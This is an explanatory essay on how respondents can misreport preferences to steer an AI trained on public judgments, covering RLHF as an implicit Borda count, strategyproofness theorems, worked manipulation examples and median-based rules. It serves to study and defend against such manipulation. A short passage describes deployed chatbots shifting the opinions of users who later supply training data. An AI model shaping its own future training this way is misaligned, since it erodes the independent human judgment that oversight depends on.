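# Strategic manipulation and feedback loops when public judgments train an AI's values

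## How public judgments become an AI's objective

Some developers of artificial intelligence ask members of the public how an AI system should behave, and use the answers to train it. Such an answer is an elicited judgment: a vote on a proposed rule, a choice between two chatbot replies, or a view on which of two policies leaves a group of people better off. Once these answers shape a system that many people use, some respondents have a reason to give a misreport, an answer that differs from what they believe, to influence the result. A group can also organise a campaign of coordinated answers. Economists and political theorists have long studied insincere voting as part of social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Training an AI on public opinion raises the same problems and adds another, because the AI can change what people think, so that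 the developer finds different opinions the next time it asks.

### From question to deployment

A developer chooses questions, recruits respondents, collects their answers and fits a statistical model to them. An aggregation rule turns the answers into one decision, ranking or objective. This rule can be an explicit vote count, but it can also be part of the fitting step, where people may not recognize it as a vote. The developer trains the AI on the resulting objective and deploys it, and may later repeat the process with new answers from the public.

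The hidden kind is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on people's preferences. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Annotators mark which of two responses they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any response a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score as highly as possible. People judge only a sample of responses, and the reward model's scores replace their judgments for the rest.

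To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula gives the probability that a respondent prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 respondents pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 people lean mildly towards A or 70 love it and 30 hate it.

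Fitting a reward model pools the respondents' judgments by a particular rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, where the fitting problem has a solution, the result is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. For example, if three people rank three responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. If the respondents compare every pair equally often, the reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, acts as an implicit aggregation rule. Engineers therefore choose how to combine people's judgments when they choose a loss function.

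### Inferring a standard of good outcomes

A developer could also use comparisons to infer the standard behind people's choices, then apply it to cases nobody has judged. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for a social welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for a whole group from how well each member fares. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 each. A judge who adds up benefits prefers the first, and a judge who looks at the worst-off person prefers the second.

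Pardeshi and colleagues place both judges in one family, the weighted power means. With positive benefits u_1 to u_d for d people, and weights w_1 to w_d that sum to 1, the score is

M = (w_1·u_1^p + … + w_d·u_d^p)^(1/p)

The number p represents the judge's attitude to inequality. At p = 1 the formula is a weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, known as Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the benefit of the worst-off person. For example, with equal weights, the outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) score 2.5 and 2 at p = 1, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. At p = 0 both score 2. At p = −1 they score 1.6 and 2, so the equal outcome ranks higher. The analyst can therefore infer from one sincere answer to this comparison whether p is above or below zero, and can narrow the range further with comparisons that tie at other values of p. The fitted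 p is a learned criterion, meaning a standard of good outcomes estimated from judgments, which a developer could use to train or steer an AI.

People make mistakes when they compare options, and Pardeshi and colleagues account for this with a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula. It replaces the difference in reward with the difference in log welfare, multiplied by a factor for how sharply the judge discriminates. They also treat a simpler case, in which each comparison has the same probability ρ of being mislabeled. The number of comparisons needed then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so an error rate of 10% multiplies the requirement by about 1.6, and one of 40% multiplies it by 25. Group size d matters much less if the weights are known (the requirement grows with log d) than if the analyst must also learn them (d log d). These guarantees assume that errors are random. If a respondent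 misreports on purpose, the errors all bias the result in the same direction, and collecting more data does not remove that bias.

The evidence that the method works comes from simulation. Pardeshi and colleagues took benefit estimates for 18 stakeholders of an American food-donation charity, chose a "true" p and a set of weights, and generated noisy judgments from them. Their algorithm largely recovered the chosen values from these judgments. However, its estimates of p varied more when it received comparisons and the true p was −1.62 than when it received numerical welfare scores and the true p was positive. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative. This would make a strong concern for equality harder to measure, since such a concern shows up as a negative p.

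The method also assumes a single judge, a policy maker whose past decisions reveal one consistent attitude, but a public consists of many judges. An analyst can pool everyone's comparisons as if one person had made them, or estimate a criterion for each person and then combine the estimates. Both approaches reintroduce an aggregation rule.

### Two exercises with the public

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise and its many judgment calls, as does a research paper of the same name by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024). The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the participants, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to have recently talked about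 generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this screening had produced confused, off-topic statements. The sample therefore represented Americans in general less well than those who already followed AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Starting from 21 examples, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or infeasible, which left 275. Polis had sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept the statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both. This excluded some of the deepest disagreements, including a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Staff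 then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training.

The resulting list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, overlapped by about half with the one its employees had written. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution, using a grader model instead of people to pick which of two responses better fit a principle. The two models performed alike on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotype bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, a difference Anthropic describes as clear but small. Both were research models, and Claude at the time relied on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

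OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise closer to a product. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants did not review the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that this model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

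Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, and separately an automated procedure, turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to a secondary summary, *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, the adopted changes included a clarification that allows political content for a broad audience. The proposals not taken up included those for tailored political content and for erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

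These answers can influence deployed models indirectly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and lists collective alignment as one of its public feedback mechanisms. If internal reviewers agree, a respondent's ranking can change a sentence of the Spec, and that sentence can change how models are trained.

The 2026 successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), uses the same participants' answers more directly. It released about 15,000 criteria that they had written and rated across 986 prompts. In a follow-up study with 982 new and returning participants, the response that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues also used the scores to compare models in the GPT-5 family. They present the dataset primarily as a tool for diagnosis and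 research, and report no deployed model trained on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* studied 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries, and found that their preferences vary far more than the responses of 21 leading language models. Its contribution is to research on how to collect and learn from such varied preferences. Among these exercises, only OpenAI's revision of the Spec has a documented path to models in public use.

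### Where distortion can enter

How much one person's misreport affects an AI's objective depends on seemingly minor details of the scoring. In the fuller version of CoVal's scoring, Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by its average rating, from −10 to 10, times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could write in their own criteria, but other participants never saw them, so each one was rated only by its author. If the author gave it a 10, its weight was 10 × 1 = 10, the same as that of a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). Participants had little reason to exploit this in a research dataset. They would have more reason if the same formula set a product's objective and they could work out what they would gain by exaggerating.

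A campaign also has to get into the sample. Anthropic considered finding participants through social media advertisements, newspaper opinion pieces or chains of personal referral before it settled on a survey company. An organised group can send its own members to answer an open call. A recruited panel makes this harder, but a group or a single actor with many accounts may still get in.

The AI's own influence acts earlier, on what respondents believe. Someone who has spent a year discussing politics with a chatbot may sincerely report a view that the chatbot helped to form. Anthropic's screening questions selected people who were already talking and reading about such systems, so even a first survey may not record opinions free of this influence. A feedback loop forms when a developer retrains on opinions that its previous model has shifted. Checks for honesty will not detect this because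 respondents are reporting what they believe.

### Unstable answers

Answers can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that many responses in preference datasets are not stable preferences. Some are non-attitudes, which people give because they are expected to answer. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from what the wording brings to mind.

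In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, researchers found 44 cases in which one annotator scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a rephrasing of it 0. In a broader count for PluriHarms, 36% of similar pairs differed by 15 points or more, but this is weaker evidence of instability because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and deserved different ratings.

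The instability also doesn't average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An auditor who saw only the gap between the two groups might suspect a manipulation campaign. Inattention is a more innocent explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

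Asking people the same question twice helps identify unstable answers, but it cannot show that consistent answers are sincere. A person without a settled view tends to answer differently the second time, while a person who has decided to exaggerate can give the same false answer both times. Opinions that an AI has changed may also be stable. Repeated questions can therefore remove some noise before an audit for manipulation, but they cannot replace the audit.

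### Five people and one weight

A small example can show strategy at work when views are stable and known. Five people each state the weight an AI should give to equality when it compares outcomes for a group, from 0 (equality counts for nothing) to 1 (nothing else counts). Their true views are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If all five answer sincerely, the mean is 0.48 and the median, the middle answer, is 0.4.

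## Who gains by answering insincerely

Suppose the developer trains the AI on the mean of the five answers, 0.48. The person whose true view is 0.6 considers that too low. If she reports 1.0 and the others stay sincere, the mean rises to 0.56, which is 0.04 away from her view instead of 0.12.

In a group of n people, a respondent who wants the result to be t should report n·t minus the sum of the other answers, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. For the person at 0.6, the formula gives 5 × 0.6 − 1.8 = 1.2, so she reports 1. The table repeats the calculation for each person, assuming the other four answer sincerely.

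| True view | Best report | Result | Gain (how much closer the result comes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The last column shows each person's regret, the most they could gain by misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if every respondent's regret is zero in every situation. Under the mean, all five people could gain by misreporting. The moderates could gain most here because they have the most room to exaggerate, while the person at 0.9 can add only 0.1 to her answer.

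### When everyone exaggerates

If all five people follow the table, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.4. These reports form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. The people at 0.2 and 0.3 want a lower mean but already report 0, and the people at 0.6 and 0.9 want a higher one but already report 1. The person at 0.4 already has the mean she wants.

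No other result is stable. If it were 0.5, for example, the three people with views below 0.5 would all report 0 and pull it back down to 0.4. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove that averaging has a single equilibrium outcome in general and give a formula for it. When n people have equal weight, the outcome is the median of their true views and the fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n−1)/n. Here, that is the median of the views 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and the fixed numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, which is 0.4.

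The median of the five true views is also 0.4, but only by coincidence. If those views were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the median would be 0.1, but strategic averaging would still produce 0.4.

Exaggeration also damages the data. The developer records three people as caring nothing about equality and two as caring only about equality, although nobody in the group holds either view. The developer then cannot recover the true views if it later wants to apply a different rule to the same answers or study how opinion varies.

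### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that there are limits to fixing this by choosing a better rule. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Every other rule has some combination of rankings in which somebody gains by misreporting.

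Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two options, because voting for the option you like less can only hurt you. A developer who asks only yes-or-no questions doesn't necessarily get this protection. If the answers feed into a single model, the real options are all the models that could result, and there are far more than two.

A better way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to relax its requirement that people may hold any ranking. In the five-person example, each person has an ideal weight and likes a result less the further it is from that weight, so nobody ranks both 0 and 1 above 0.5. The theorem does not apply to preferences restricted like this, and the median is strategyproof.

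Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking alone or only ever chooses between the same two options. The best-known example is the random dictatorship, which draws one respondent at random and adopts their favourite. Respondents gain nothing by lying, because an answer has an effect only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome.

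However, a random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this for AI systems whose users value each response as a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the best achievable welfare can be arbitrarily many times higher than under a random dictatorship. Large gaps arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, because the person drawn to decide is nearly always in the majority.

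Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, because the extreme pattern did not occur, and it lost less where majorities were larger. But they estimated people's preferences from these same choices, which assumes that people chose sincerely.

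### The Borda count inside a reward model

These results apply to standard RLHF even though it holds no explicit vote, because fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count. The proof of this in *Distributional Preference Learning* assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a scoring function that can take any value. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the Borda count is an idealised description of it.

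Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Jean-Charles de Borda himself said he intended it "for only honest men". Because an option earns points for each option ranked below it, a voter can hurt her favourite's main rival by ranking it below options she likes even less.

In the earlier example, three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If one of A's supporters moves B to the bottom of her ranking, B drops to 6 and ties with A. If all three do so, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

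B's two supporters like A least, so they now have a reason to misreport as well. If both put C first, C wins with 7 points to A's 6. Each side's misreport makes sense given the other side's answers, but together they produce a winner that all five people consider worse than B.

In a dataset of comparisons, A's supporters would misreport this way by marking C as better than B. They would not have to lie about A, so an auditor who checked only their judgments of A would find nothing wrong.

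Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that RLHF on pooled comparisons is strategyproof under certain conditions. The Borda problem arises when the trained system always gives the response with the highest score, whereas they model a system that picks between two responses at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap between their scores. They prove that such a system benefits each person exactly as much, on average, as one that answers every query by drawing a random annotator and copying their choice. This is close to a random dictatorship, and it gives annotators the same reason to be sincere.

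The result depends on annotators never making errors and on queries in deployment resembling those in training. If sincere answers are noisy, annotators can again gain by exaggerating. Someone who mildly prefers A to B might sincerely mark A as better 60% of the time. Her benefit rises with the share of comparisons that A wins, so she does better to mark A every time. This overstates a real preference, unlike burying B under C, which reverses one. A developer who trains a model hard towards the highest-scoring response moves it closer to the Borda case.

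### Two labelers and a feigned dislike

The Borda count uses only the order in which people rank options. Some newer training methods also estimate how strongly each labeler values different qualities in a response. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can manipulate these methods too.

In their model, each response has a list of numbers called features, and each labeler has parameters for how much that labeler values each feature. A labeler's utility is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its parameter. Suppose the first feature measures how detailed the response is and the second how cautious it is. Labeler 1 has parameters (1, 0) and cares only about detail. Labeler 2 has parameters (0, 1) and cares only about caution. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2), and response b has features (3/4, 0).

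Response a gives each labeler a utility of 1/2, for a total of 1. Response b gives 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2, for a total of 3/4. If both labelers answer sincerely, a method that maximises total utility picks a.

Now labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution by answering as though her parameters were (1, −1). Her apparent utility from a falls to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, while her apparent utility from b is still 3/4. The apparent totals are 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method picks b. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to zero. Any second parameter below −1/2 flips the choice, so a milder pretence would also have worked.

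Labelers in this model only compare responses, and the developer infers their parameters from a large and varied set of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labeler 1 would choose b over a about 56% of the time if she answered sincerely, because her utilities for the two differ by only 1/4. If she pretended to dislike caution, she would choose b about 68% of the time. Over 20 such comparisons, she would choose b roughly 14 times instead of 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

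Protecting the worst-off labeler does not remove the incentive to answer insincerely. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. They keep the two responses and labeler 1, but give labeler 2 the parameters (1/2, 1/2). With sincere answers, response a gives both labelers 1/2, while response b gives labeler 2 only 3/8, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 again pretends to dislike caution, she appears to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b and her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

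### One labeler against a hundred

The welfare loss in the first example is modest, from a total of 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a second case in which one strategic labeler destroys almost all of the welfare. This case depends on a feature that nobody cares about.

In a version with 101 labelers and rounded numbers, 100 labelers care slightly about feature 1, with a parameter of 0.01 each, and the last cares only about feature 2, with a parameter of 1. Response a has about 0.9999 of feature 1 and nothing else. Response b has 0.01 of feature 2 and about 0.99995 of feature 3, which no one values. With sincere answers, the total utility is about 1 for a and 0.01 for b, so the method picks a.

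The last labeler gets nothing from response a, so she claims to care only about feature 3, with a parameter of 1. Response b now appears to be worth 0.99995 to her, slightly more than a is worth to the other hundred combined, so the method picks b. She gains 0.01, the others get nothing, and total welfare falls by 99%. The loss approaches 100% as feature 2 becomes rarer in response b.

The construction lets one person claim a preference a hundred times stronger than anyone else's. If the developer rescaled every labeler's parameters to the same overall strength, the hundred others would easily outvote her and the attack would fail. The method still wouldn't be strategyproof, since labeler 1 in the two-person example could gain by exaggerating her dislike of caution even after rescaling. But the argument for a near-total loss of welfare depends on a method that accepts claimed intensity without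 adjustment. Kleine Buening and colleagues also add up utilities in this proof, although they define welfare as the average per labeler. The absolute loss per person is correspondingly small, but the proportion lost is the same.

### What a guarantee of sincerity can cost

A developer who wants a rule that nobody can manipulate may have to accept a large loss of quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare.

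The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. Each option gets its own feature, so labelers can rank the options in any order. Every labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else near zero. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule built from it. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must be a dictatorship or have only two possible winners.

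Suppose one of five labelers is the dictator. Her favourite is everyone else's last choice. The other four share a favourite, which she values at 0.99. The rule picks her favourite, for a total welfare of about 1, when the option the others prefer would have given 4.99. The second possibility, a rule limited to two options, does even worse when all five labelers want something outside that pair, since total welfare is then close to zero.

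Randomizing the rule does not improve the bound. Suppose each of the five has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. That compromise is worth about 5 in total, and each favourite about 1. A lottery among dictators adopts one person's favourite, so it never picks the compromise. A rule that chooses between two fixed options could pick the compromise only if it were one of the two. The proof allows so many possible compromises that some are very unlikely to be in a randomly chosen pair.

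Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the claim to the worst case in their published abstract. With 1,000 labelers, the bound is 0.1% of the best achievable welfare, but this does not mean that a strategyproof rule would usually lose 99.9%. Suppose 900 labelers value one response at 1, the other 100 value a different response at 1, and nobody values anything else. A random dictatorship delivers about 91% of the best achievable welfare on average. The ceiling of 1/k falls as the number of labelers, k, grows because a larger group allows a more lopsided conflict, but real groups may never have a conflict that extreme.

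The bound also compares strategyproof methods with an ideal that assumes the developer knows what everyone wants. A manipulable method reaches that ideal only if people answer sincerely despite the incentive not to. To choose between a strategyproof method and a manipulable one, a developer needs to know how much welfare the manipulable method loses once people respond to its incentives, which the theorem doesn't quantify. The theorem also allows any preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method that does better under narrower assumptions.

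### Does one person in a thousand matter?

One objection is that a single respondent has little reason to exaggerate. In a sample of 1,000, a person who reports 1.0 instead of 0.6 moves the mean by 0.0004.

An individual gains little by misreporting, but many small misreports can add up. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people want the AI to put a weight of 0.71 on equality and 300 want zero. Sincere answers give a mean of about 0.50. If everyone exaggerates, 700 people report 1 and 300 report 0, and the mean is 0.70. This is an equilibrium, since the larger group still wants slightly more and the smaller group still wants less. The exaggeration raises the AI's weight on equality by 0.2, although no individual moves it by more than 0.0003 and nobody has to coordinate.

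*Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) finds that if everyone answers strategically and the average true view is 1/2, the equilibrium result in the limit lies within roughly 0.2 of that average in either direction. Using the mean therefore limits the damage, though 0.2 is still a fifth of the whole scale.

The personal gain from exaggerating is small, but even a slight wish to influence the result might be enough, because moving a slider to the end takes no more effort than placing it at 0.71. People who care about answering accurately, or who do not care what the AI does, have no reason to exaggerate.

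The objection also assumes that everyone answers every question. The reviews in OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, if spread evenly over the 986 released prompts, come to only about 5 to 20 people per prompt. If a developer used the judgments on each prompt to decide how a model should answer it, each respondent would have about as much influence as a member of a committee that size. When a reward model pools judgments across prompts, one person's influence on any single one of the model's answers is harder to calculate.

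### How much a manipulator needs to know

The calculations so far assume that a manipulator knows how everyone else will answer. For the mean, a rough guess is often enough. Someone who wants a weight of 0.9 can be fairly sure the result will be lower, so she should report 1. Someone who wants 0.5 needs a better idea of where the others stand, because exaggerating in the wrong direction makes the result worse for her. Rankings are more complicated, since there are many ways to misreport and most do not help.

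Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much information manipulation requires under eight voting methods. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to act as a single strategic voter in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

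- how many voters rank each candidate first;
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes, without the numbers;
- which candidate wins each head-to-head contest;
- the margins of those contests;
- the order of the margins from smallest to largest;
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely.

The network then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured its average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. They also calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

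The Borda count was highly manipulable even when a network knew only who would win each head-to-head contest. Only larger networks could learn to exploit some of the other methods, which suggests that the strategy for Borda is relatively simple. Knowing the margins as well made manipulating Borda more profitable but helped little with most of the other methods. First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, networks given these totals could profitably manipulate only plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, and perhaps, barely, Borda.

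Some voting methods that are manipulable in theory proved hard to manipulate in practice. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, the ideal manipulator did well but networks with limited information gained little. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle resolves circular majorities by discarding the weakest defeat in each cycle. In one set of simulations, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks found no profitable way to manipulate either method.

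These findings matter for RLHF because it resembles the Borda count. If a developer publishes which responses beat which in one round, respondents in the next round have the kind of information that was enough to manipulate Borda in the simulations. Withholding those results until collection ends would make manipulation harder, but it would also make the process somewhat less transparent.

Annotators are only partly comparable to the neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained to manipulate elections. The networks practised on huge numbers of elections with at most six candidates, and all the other voters were sincere. An annotator sees a handful of responses and may never learn how others judged them. Holliday and colleagues acknowledge that one voter among thousands can almost never change the outcome. They also point out that people could use such a network to help them manipulate,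 so the difficulty of working out a good strategy by hand may not protect a developer for long.

### How often people misreport

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that respondents can gain by misreporting, and Holliday and colleagues show that software can find such misreports. Neither group measured what human respondents do when their answers train an AI, so a developer cannot tell from this work how many people would act on the incentive to misreport.

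Existing preference datasets cannot easily fill this gap, because counting misreports requires knowing what each person truly believes, and the datasets contain only what people said. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, they would have counted any strategic answers as real preferences. An unusually extreme answer is only weak evidence of misreporting, since some people do hold extreme views.

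Laboratory voting experiments avoid this problem when the experimenter assigns each participant a preferred outcome and pays them more the closer the result comes to it, because the experimenter then knows what a sincere answer would be. In such experiments with trimmed means, which discard the highest and lowest answers before averaging, participants kept exaggerating their answers towards the extremes unless the rule discarded nearly everything except the middle.

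This shows that people can recognise the incentive and act on it when money depends on the result. It does not measure the rate of insincere answers in AI training, where a paid annotator usually earns the same whatever the model learns. Annotators who care about a political or moral question might behave more like the laboratory voters, and OpenAI's participants also disagreed most with its written rules on such questions. A developer could estimate this rate by assigning participants a preferred model behaviour, paying them according to how closely the trained model matches it, and comparing their answers with those of a group whose pay is fixed.

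## Aggregation rules and payments that reward sincere answers

A developer can choose a procedure under which people gain nothing by misreporting, even without knowing how many would otherwise do so. An and Du describe data collection as mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people who pursue their own aims still produce a good collective result. The developer can change the aggregation rule, or pay and charge respondents according to their answers. Each approach depends on assumptions about what respondents want.

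### The median and its relatives

A person has single-peaked preferences along a scale if she has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. She may mind a move in one direction more than the same move in the other, so someone whose ideal weight on equality is 0.4 could prefer 0.9 to 0.3.

When everyone has such preferences, the median is strategyproof. In the five-person example, with true views of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.4. The person at 0.6 would like a higher result, but if she reports 1, two answers still lie above 0.4 and two below, so the median stays at 0.4. She can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which lowers it and makes her worse off. The person at 0.2 wants a lower result but can only raise it, and the person at 0.4 already gets the result she wants. The same reasoning holds whatever the others report,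 so nobody needs to guess what the others will say.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of AI training, every strategyproof rule gives each respondent her favourite result from a menu fixed by the other people's answers. If the others report 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, someone whose true view is 0.6 can move the median anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, and a sincere answer gets her 0.4, the best she can do. She could move the mean anywhere from 0.36 to 0.56, but a sincere answer would get her only 0.48.

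With an even number of respondents, many people would take the midpoint of the two middle answers, but a respondent can manipulate that result. If the views are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.45, and the person at 0.6 could move it to exactly 0.6 by reporting 0.9. A developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand to use, say, the lower of the two middle answers.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules that use only people's ideal points, treat all respondents alike, and never pick a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. He proved that when n people have single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of their n answers and n − 1 fixed numbers. The developer has to choose the fixed numbers before seeing any answers.

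For five people, fixed numbers of 0, 0, 1 and 1 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Fixed numbers of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the result that Renault and Trannoy derived for averaging when everyone exaggerates. A developer who accepts that result can apply this rule directly and collect sincere answers instead of zeros and ones.

The choice matters most when opinion is divided. In the earlier case of three people at 0.1 and two at 0.9, the two have no effect on the ordinary median, which is 0.1, while the rule with evenly spaced fixed numbers gives 0.4. Neither rule gives anyone a reason to lie, so strategyproofness doesn't determine which is fairer to the minority.

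### What the median costs, and when it fails

One way to measure how well a result fits people's true views is to sum the squared distances between them. The mean makes this sum as small as possible. In the original example, the sum is 0.308 at the mean and 0.34 at the median, about 10% more. If three people want 0 and two want 1, it is 1.2 at the mean and 2 at the median, or 67% more. In a large, almost evenly split group, the median's sum can approach twice the mean's, but it cannot exceed that.

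People can also manipulate the median if their preferences have more than one peak. Suppose someone thinks an AI should either fully answer a type of question (1) or refuse it (0), and considers a half-answer (0.5) worst of all. Her favourite is 1, and four other people report 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. If she reports 1, the median is 0.5, her least preferred result. If she reports 0, the median is 0, which she likes better. A developer should therefore check whether people at each end of its scale prefer the middle to the opposite end.

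### Several values at once

Most value questions involve more than one scale. The obvious way to handle them is to take the median on each scale separately. This is strategyproof if each person's ideal on one scale doesn't depend on the results on the others, and if the developer can use any resulting combination of medians.

The second condition often fails. Suppose three people each divide a total weight of 1 among honesty, helpfulness and caution. Ann answers (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), Ben (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and Cara (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The medians are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.7. If the developer rescales them to sum to 1, the weights become about (0.57, 0.29, 0.14).

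Cara can now gain by lying. If she reports (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the medians become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and rescaling gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is closer to her true view on all three values. The rescaling made the procedure manipulable, even though each median on its own could not be manipulated.

### Fitting a model to people's answers

A developer can also fit a model to predict what people would want in new cases. Suppose each respondent sees one request and rates from 0 to 1 how cautious the AI should be with it. The developer then fits a line that predicts that rating from a known feature of the request, such as how dangerous the topic is.

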